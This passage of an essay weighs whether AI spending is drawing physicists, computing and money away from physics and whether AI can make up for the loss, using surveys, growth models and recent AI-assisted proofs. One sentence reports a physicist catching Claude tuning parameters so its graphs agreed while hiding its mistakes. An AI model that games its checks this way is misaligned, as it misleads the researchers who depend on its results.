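| Lost funding for a planned activity, such as a grant | 19% |
| Lost hours or responsibilities | 4% |
| Lost a job | 2% |
| Retired or took a buyout early | 2% |
| Did not know | 12% |

AIP's August newsletter reported that most respondents had experienced adverse effects, which may be true for questions about conferences or recruiting from abroad but is not true for this question.

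The 19% could be too high or too low as an estimate for working physicists. People who had lost a grant may have been more likely to respond, but about a fifth of the respondents were retired and had few grants. Only a quarter gave physicist as their main profession, while 27% were astronomers and 16% were medical physicists, many of whom work in hospitals.

In *Careers, Identity, and Change Across the Physical Sciences* (Owens, 2026), about half the respondents named AI among the three most important issues facing science, compared with 74% who named federal funding. Of those who chose AI, about 82% thought it could be both beneficial and harmful. Even so, nearly four in five respondents would probably or definitely encourage a talented young person to enter the physical sciences.

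*More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29% of new physics PhDs without American citizenship had left the country by the winter after graduating in 2024–25, up from 16% a year earlier. Among American citizens the share was almost 12%, up from about 5% two years before. The American Institute of Physics did not ask why they left, but Mulvey thinks changes to visas and science funding certainly contributed.

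Physicists who leave the United States don't necessarily leave physics. Of the PhDs from 2017 and 2018 who went abroad, over half of the non-citizens and almost all the Americans had taken postdocs. If recent leavers resemble them, laboratories in other countries are gaining many of the physicists that American laboratories are losing.

Fewer people are also starting doctorates. Feder (2026), in *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, reports that enrolment in American physics PhD programmes fell by 8% in autumn 2025 and, according to early figures, by another 13% to 18% in 2026. Together, these declines would put enrolment 20% to 25% below its 2024 level. International students accounted for most of the decline, which again suggests that visas and funding explain it more than the appeal of AI does.

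Biomedical research offers a useful comparison, because AI companies presumably recruit fewer people from it. In March 2025, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories and received 916 complete responses. They asked how likely people were to stay in academia, how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having pursued a PhD. Respondents answered each question for the present and for six months earlier:

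| | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

The survey measured intentions, and only 8.3% of the people contacted responded. Upset respondents may also remember the past as better than it was, which Azoulay and colleagues could check only for the satisfaction question, because 262 respondents had already answered it in 2024. Even so, a 22-point fall in a field with fewer AI job offers suggests that political uncertainty alone can turn many young scientists against an academic career. Physicists who give the same answer today may also be reacting to that uncertainty.

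### Physicists who left before AI

American physicists have left the field in large numbers before. In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon's government cut research spending while students protested against universities' military ties. Physics Today describes a 15-year crash, worse than the one during the Great Depression, in which many young scientists left. The historian David Kaiser found that 1,053 people competed for 53 jobs through AIP's placement service in 1971. The number of physics doctorates fell by roughly 40% over the following decade.

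Many physicists moved into finance in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks needed people who could calculate the value of options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The standard equation for this can be rewritten as the one physicists use for the spread of heat. Emanuel Derman, a former particle physicist, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985. More physicists followed after the Cold War ended and Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, whose laboratory employed about 2,000 people.

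In both periods, physicists left when money for physics ran short, and many went to whichever industry was paying for mathematical skill. Without the AI boom, some of those now joining AI companies would probably have gone into finance or ordinary software. Suppose AI companies provide 20% of the permanent jobs physicists take, while the share of those jobs outside physics rises from 63% to 70%. Then at most about seven of the 20 percentage points could be people whom AI drew out of physics, and the rest would be people who were leaving anyway.

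The departures probably did physics less harm than the cuts behind them. The cancelled collider would have collided protons at about three times the energy the Large Hadron Collider reaches, and might have found the Higgs boson years earlier. No amount of talent could have made up for losing it. But the collapse of the 1970s also led fewer people to train as physicists, and nobody can know what those who didn't would have discovered.

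Some of the money made in finance later went to physics. In 2006, after a federal budget shortfall, Jim Simons, a mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and several colleagues gave $13 million to keep a nuclear physics collider running at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

### Whether the economy gains

In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that a country's growth depends partly on the occupations its most able people choose. These people tend to choose work where they can apply their ability on a large scale and keep much of what they earn from it. Technology advances when they start or improve companies, but growth suffers when they turn to rent-seeking, which means capturing wealth that others have created. The three economists found that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster and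 those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly. This was only a correlation, and fast-growing countries may simply need more engineers.

Their argument helps explain why AI companies can pay so much. Hundreds of millions of people can use the same software, so a researcher who makes a model slightly better can earn a company a lot of money. A physicist who discovers something about neutrinos may also benefit many people eventually, but no employer can collect that benefit. Physicists' pay is therefore a poor guide to what their work is worth to the economy.

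Suppose a cosmologist's research and teaching are worth $300,000 a year to the public, and a university pays her $70,000. An AI company offers her $250,000 because her work would bring in $300,000 of sales. If $200,000 of those sales would otherwise have gone to a rival with a nearly identical product, she gains $180,000 by moving, but the economy loses $300,000 of benefits and gains only about $100,000. If her work instead makes possible a product that nobody else would have offered, all $300,000 of sales could be new, and other companies might learn from it too.

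Some financial work is useful, such as the options companies use to protect themselves against changes in prices or exchange rates. But a trader who spends heavily to buy shares a thousandth of a second before anyone else mostly takes profit from other traders. Mathematical models also helped banks misjudge the risk of the mortgage investments behind the 2008 crisis.

AI research looks more useful than high-speed trading, because scientists and companies can build on better models. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so a physicist who helps one match a rival's latest release adds less than her salary suggests. The case for a net gain is strongest when the physicist had little chance of a physics post anyway, and weakest when she is unusually able and her work has large spillovers. There are no data on how many physicists of the second kind have left.

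### Why AI chips do not suit every simulation

Double precision uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about 16 significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, and the 16-bit formats common in AI keep only two to four. Some AI calculations now use eight bits or even four.

AI can tolerate this because a language model needs only a rough score for each possible next word. Slightly rounding the scores rarely changes which word ranks highest. Training already involves a lot of randomness, and later adjustments correct many of the errors.

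A physics simulation may not tolerate low-precision numbers. The Sun is about 150 million kilometres from Earth, and a 32-bit number of that size can change only in steps of about 16 kilometres. If a program moves a spacecraft three kilometres at a time at that distance, the computer rounds away every move and the spacecraft's recorded position never changes. A 64-bit number can record the same distance to within about 0.03 millimetres.

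Higher-precision arithmetic takes up more space on a chip. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a manufacturer can fit nearly five 32-bit multipliers, or over twenty 16-bit ones, into the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less time to move. That is why chip makers with mostly AI customers favour low precision.

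Physicists can avoid part of the problem by mixing low and double precision. They find an approximate solution quickly in low precision, calculate how far off it is in double precision, and then solve for the correction in low precision. After a few rounds, the answer can be nearly as accurate as if the whole calculation had used 64 bits. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, performs about 1.35 billion billion calculations a second on the standard 64-bit test, and over eight times as many on a version that allows this method. Researchers who calculate how quarks bind together have used the method for years. It suits problems that reduce to large sets of equations with a checkable answer, but it helps much less when each step of a simulation depends on the last.

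Some experiments need little numerical precision. The LHCb detector uses several hundred graphics processors to decide within moments which collisions to keep. Physicists there have benefited from video games and, later, AI, which did much to improve the price and performance of these chips.

### The new American supercomputers

The Department of Energy is buying machines for both purposes. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists its new systems:

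| Laboratory | Successor to a general scientific machine | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Discovery, after Frontier | Lux, with AMD |
| Argonne | ALCF-4, after Aurora | Equinox and Solstice, with Oracle and Nvidia |
| Berkeley | Doudna, after Perlmutter | None listed |

The department's timeline shows when the machines will run but not how it will divide their computing hours between AI and simulation. The names in the last column are an imperfect guide, because a large enough AI machine can also run big simulations. Nvidia announced in 2025 that Solstice would have 100,000 of its Blackwell processors. At 40 trillion double-precision calculations a second each, they could in principle do 4 billion billion a second together, about twice Frontier's theoretical maximum. The total would be much lower if Argonne received the later Blackwell Ultra version, which has very little double-precision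 hardware.

The effect on physicists depends largely on who gets to use the machines. The companies helping to pay for them expect a share of the computing time, and researchers on Genesis projects will want another. Some physicists will get time through Genesis. The initial partners in its shared computing platform include the national collaboration that calculates the behaviour of quarks, and the 2026 call for proposals offered money for adapting older simulation programs to new processors. A group whose program runs badly on AI chips would have to rewrite it or compete harder for time on Discovery and Doudna.

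If the three AI machines are additions, simulation loses nothing directly, and the three successor machines should give it more capacity than it has now. AI investment would still displace simulation if simulation got fewer useful hours than the same public money would have provided on general machines. Testing that would require usage records by field for the new systems, and many of those systems are not yet running.

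### What laboratories pay

Laboratories that buy their own computers face a more immediate problem with memory. AI processors use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data very quickly. Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, has said that making it takes about three times as much silicon as making the same amount of ordinary memory. A factory that switches to high-bandwidth memory therefore gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it makes. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

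How much rising memory prices affect a laboratory depends on memory's share of its computing costs. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a £1 million cluster and its price doubles, the same cluster costs £1.2 million, and the original budget buys about 17% fewer machines. Because AI demand is the main cause of the shortage, this counts as displacement even when the physics budget hasn't changed. The displacement may be temporary, since memory prices have often collapsed once new factories opened, though factories take years to build.

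Processors are harder to judge because double-precision performance from Nvidia now costs more, but a group that can use lower precision gets far more for its money than it did ten years ago.

Particle physicists are especially exposed to rising prices for computing equipment. The experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have generally planned on a flat computing budget that buys 10% to 20% more capacity each year as prices fall. At 15% a year, the same money buys twice as much after five years. If prices only stopped falling for five years, the experiments would have half the computing power they had planned for, just as an upgraded collider began to produce several times as much data.

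## Whether AI can supply the discoveries itself

Premise 5, that AI will not make up for what physics loses, could be about economic growth or about physics itself. AI would only have to add enough useful research of any kind to protect growth, but to protect physics it would have to answer the questions about nature that the missing physicists and detectors would have answered.

### AI systems as extra researchers

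The idea production function, which links research effort to technological progress, works the same way whether the researchers are people or machines. If an AI system could do everything a scientist does, each copy would add one researcher. A company can copy a trained system onto more chips within minutes, while raising and educating a new physicist takes more than 25 years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. According to the paper, the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking. In the semi-endogenous model with $\beta$ at 3, steady growth of 1.4% a year requires research effort to grow by 4.3% a year, so progress ten times as fast would require 43% a year. No country could train scientists at that rate, but the computing power used to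 train leading AI models has grown by about 350% a year since 2010.

The calculation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no AI system can do a task, a million copies can't do it either.

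### Why the slowest stage limits the rest

Suppose a research project has ten stages, each lasting a month. AI makes nine of them 100 times faster, but the tenth, an experiment, still takes a month. The other nine now take less than three days in total, so the project takes about 33 days instead of ten months and is about nine times faster. Even if those nine stages took no time, the project would be only ten times faster. If the experiment had originally taken half of the total time, the project could be at most twice as fast.

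A laboratory can get around this limit by running several experiments at once, which takes more equipment, or by replacing some experiments with simulations. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$ (sigma). If $\sigma$ is zero, the inputs cannot replace each other at all. If it is 1 or more, making some tasks infinitely productive makes total output infinite. If it is below 1, the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, keep output finite.

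Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the gain:

$$\frac{\text{output afterwards}}{\text{output before}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of costs spent on the tasks that become infinitely productive. The results depend heavily on $\sigma$:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | $\sigma$ = 0.3 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
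|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work, a third of the economy | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Nine-tenths of a research project | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3 for the whole economy, so in their calculation unlimited free cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. They hold everything else constant, and the gain would be larger if workers moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. The last row applies their formula to the ten-stage project, where $\sigma$ is in effect 0.5 because the stages follow one another. Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\sigma$ for scientific research in general.

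### Slow growth or an explosion

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation, which they extended from production to research. As machines take over a task, its output gets cheaper, and people spend a larger share of their income on what machines still can't do well. American farms, for example, became many times more productive and now account for only about 1% of GDP. Growth then depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. But the economists also found that growth could explode if machines did every task in both production and research.

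*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti found that in the American economy since 1950, machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would have been lost. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. If automation happened at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

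They then simulated two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers did, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work. American output per hour rose by 2.4% over the past year, so the economy is not on the faster path so far.

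Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with many research sectors, where discoveries in one sector help research in others and higher output funds more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, also find explosive growth once people can invest in more capital, even though the last tasks are automated slowly.

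In reality, shortages of energy or materials would stop growth long before it became infinite. The models differ mainly in how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. In the ten-stage project, the gain is limited to tenfold as long as people do a tenth of the work. If AI takes over half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if AI halves the remaining human share every year, the limit doubles every year.

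Even AI research may not accelerate by itself. Tadepalli calculates that it would only if AI systems learned new research tasks fast enough and their running costs also fell fast enough. Recent progress meets both conditions in 49% of his simulations, and running costs are usually the bigger obstacle. He leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use much of their computing power for experiments, which could slow progress if thinking can't replace those experiments.

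### Problems solved with AI in mathematics and physics

The best current evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI-generated, computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

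*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of only about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Many of the proofs have been turned into code that a computer can check, but the others may contain errors, and mathematicians still have to work out which results matter.

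Progress in mathematics is fast partly because proofs can be found and checked entirely on a computer. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of links and can reach every other within a set number of steps. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, people broke 192 records, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. The increase coincided with the arrival of new AI systems, though the record-keeping is incomplete and he does not claim that AI caused it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that progress will speed up first in formal and theoretical subjects.

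One of the best-documented AI-assisted results in theoretical physics concerns gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. In February 2026, physicists including Andrew Strominger of Harvard and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study published a formula for a type of gluon interaction that textbooks had treated as impossible. They had worked out the simplest cases by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results and guessed the general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it in about 12 hours. The formula applies only under special mathematical conditions, not in ordinary collisions, so no experiment will test it directly.

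Matthew Schwartz, also at Harvard, supervised Anthropic's Claude through a long calculation about particle collisions. The work took about two weeks, and he thought it would normally have taken about a year. He also caught the model adjusting parameters to make its graphs agree instead of looking for its mistakes. Without an expert's supervision the result would have been wrong, though models have improved since then.

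In both projects, physicists chose a well-defined problem and could check the resulting calculation. The projects are evidence that AI can do much of a theorist's work, but weaker evidence that it can discover a new law of nature, because a new law has to agree with measurements as well as with mathematics.

### Hours saved and experiments still waiting

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

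Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Some 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to test what a protein does, someone has to make it and try it in a living system.

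The seven hours add about 16% to research effort in a 45-hour week, or 12% after subtracting a quarter for checking. If every researcher gained that much and the extra hours were as productive as the others, technology would eventually be 4% to 5% more advanced. The loss estimated earlier for ending all fundamental physics is much smaller, at 1.6%, even if each physicist's work is worth ten times the average researcher's. On these assumptions, AI has already made up for any plausible loss to growth from the physics cuts.

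The estimate is probably too high. Google helped run the survey, the scientists estimated their own time savings, and they were recruited through online panels that may have included too many frequent AI users. The extra hours are also less useful if they mainly produce hypotheses that nobody has time to test. And the estimate is not evidence against the physicists' strongest claim, that discoveries about nature open new areas for other researchers to explore.

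Evidence from OpenAI's own users has similar problems. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics using a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for such a plan are more likely than others to expect this.

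In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted an early study that reported large gains from AI in an industrial laboratory. The study should not count as evidence, because MIT later said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

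### More papers on fewer topics

If AI steers scientists towards the same questions, more research may not bring proportionally more discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6% and engagement between scientists by 22%, as work moved towards subjects with plenty of data.

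Productive scientists with large groups may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference does not show that AI triples a scientist's output. The fall in the range of topics is small, and a field can sometimes benefit from concentrating on a promising method. The larger concern is subjects with little data. A physicist looking for an event that may occur once a year has much less data to train an AI system on than one studying billions of ordinary collisions.

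AI can also widen research by making neglected subjects easier to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study that found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins nobody had mapped, basic research on those proteins increased relative to others. In the paper's own model, some automation encourages companies to combine distant ideas, but beyond a certain point they turn to small improvements, because rivals using AI will soon overtake any invention.

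*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human-written papers from leading journals. About three-quarters of the AI papers used the same statistical method, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Weaker ideas accounted for 71% of the gap in quality. However, AI models also judged the papers, and those that rated the ideas were trained on past journal decisions, so they may have undervalued unfamiliar ideas.

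Using several AI systems to check one another solves only part of this problem. Castellacci and colleagues describe a study in which leading models from four companies tended to make the same mistakes in physics and chemistry. If every model learned the same wrong assumption from the same papers, their agreement is little evidence that it is true. An experiment can expose the error, because its result does not depend on what physicists have written.

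### What AI can do for fundamental physics

Some problems in fundamental physics mainly need more thought, while others mainly need new data, and many need both:

| Problem | What progress needs | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting collision rates from the Standard Model | Long calculations | Almost all of the work |
| Combining gravity with quantum mechanics | New theory, and data to choose between theories | Proposing theories and checking their consistency |
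| Differences between matter and antimatter at LHCb | Many more collisions | Selecting and analysing collisions |
| Detecting dark matter underground | Larger detectors and years of waiting | Designing detectors and filtering out false signals |
| Explaining dark energy | Maps of many more galaxies, and perhaps new theory | Measuring galaxies and comparing theories |

Physicists have sometimes made discoveries without new measurements. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory could explain, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity. Physicists today have similar unexplained results, such as neutrino mass and dark energy, and an AI system might find a theory that accounts for them. Physicists would probably want such a theory to predict something new before they accepted it.

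AI may leave theorists with more theories than they can test. If physicists propose ten consistent theories of quantum gravity today and AI systems propose ten thousand, experiments can still rule out only about the same number. DeBardeleben calls the general pattern a scarcity inversion, in which reasoning becomes abundant while laboratories run short of worthwhile questions, access to instruments and well-supported conclusions.

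Large experiments have long stages that AI can do little to shorten. Suppose physicists spend three years designing a detector, eight building it, ten collecting data and two on the final analysis. If AI makes the design and the analysis 100 times faster, the project takes about 18 years instead of 23. Robotic laboratories work best with standard samples and procedures, so they would not help much with a one-off detector. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is generally optimistic, names high-energy particle physics as an area where costly experiments will limit the speed-up.

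Better analysis can still partly replace new data. In many particle experiments, random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of collisions, so halving the error takes four times as many collisions. An AI system that finds 20% more usable collisions in the same data therefore reduces the error by about 9%.

Much larger gains are possible when the signal is hard to recognize. In 2019, physicists at the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider expected to detect pairs of Higgs bosons after an upgrade at a statistical strength of about 4, below the 5 required to claim a discovery. By 2025 they expected more than 7 from about the same number of collisions, partly because machine learning had made them much better at identifying the particles that Higgs bosons turn into. By the square-root rule, this increase is equivalent to collecting about three times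 as much data.

LHCb would need a bigger improvement than that. Without its upgrade, the experiment could miss 80% of its potential data, which would make its random errors about 2.2 times larger. AI would have to extract five times as much information from each collision to compensate, which is unlikely for measurements whose methods physicists have refined since 2010. No analysis could recover collisions that a worn-out detector never recorded, or directly reveal particles too heavy for the collider to produce.

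Premise 5 is therefore much stronger as a claim about knowledge of nature than about growth. AI could probably replace some of the theorists and data analysts that physics loses, but it can't replace a major detector. It could also offset the effect on growth through useful research in other fields, even if it answered no questions about particles.

The theory of weak links also gives governments a reason to spend more on experiments as AI improves. When AI makes hypotheses easy to generate, an extra week on an instrument becomes more valuable, because researchers can use it to test only the most promising ones. This supports funding AI and instruments together, as the Genesis Mission aims to do. The theory does not show that a collider deserves the money more than an X-ray source used by thousands of biologists and engineers.

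### Is investing in AI investing in science?

Optimists argue that spending on AI is itself investment in research, and that physics will benefit along with everything else. Genewein and his co-authors estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by three-quarters every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, which a university department could afford. AI companies also use their own systems for research. According to DeBardeleben, by mid-August OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day its research staff worked.

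But most of the computing capacity that companies are building will serve customers who are not doing science, and running AI agents for more hours will not necessarily produce more discoveries. Trammell and Korinek find that even automating research might not transform growth unless machines also take over production.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known sceptical forecast, that AI would raise American TFP by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He started from the 20% of tasks that AI could affect and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of them within the decade, which is 4.6% of all tasks. At an average cost saving of about 14%, that gives 0.66%. Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different evidence and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

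The national figures do not yet clearly contradict Acemoglu's forecast, which implies a gain of less than 0.2% so far, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in TFP. Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies well over 1%, which should be easier to see, and the Federal Reserve economists who looked for AI's effect judged it small so far. But companies usually take years to reorganize around a new technology, so Aghion and Bunel might also expect small early gains.

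The assumptions behind Acemoglu's forecast have held up less well. His figures for cost savings came from early experiments with tasks such as writing and customer service, and he expected harder tasks to benefit less. In 2026, AI agents translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, according to Genewein and colleagues. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up scientific discovery, which he did not expect to have a large effect within ten years. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces much of the disagreement among economists to whether they treat AI as a tool for doing existing work more cheaply or for finding new ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 support the second view, but few of them are likely to raise output soon.

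The optimists' case would be much stronger if TFP growth stayed high for several years in industries far from computing, or if scientists' backlogs of untested ideas began to shrink. In physics, the most persuasive result would be for an AI system to make a new prediction that an experiment then confirmed. The sceptics would gain support if the number of papers and proofs kept rising while drug approvals and confirmed discoveries about nature did not.

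Particle physicists will have a more precise test once the upgraded Large Hadron Collider starts running around 2030. Its experiments have published forecasts of how accurate their measurements should be for a given number of collisions. If the measurements beat those forecasts by a wide margin because of better analysis, AI will have replaced some of the data that physicists would otherwise have had to pay for. If errors shrink only with the square root of the number of collisions, better measurements will still depend on paying for more collisions.
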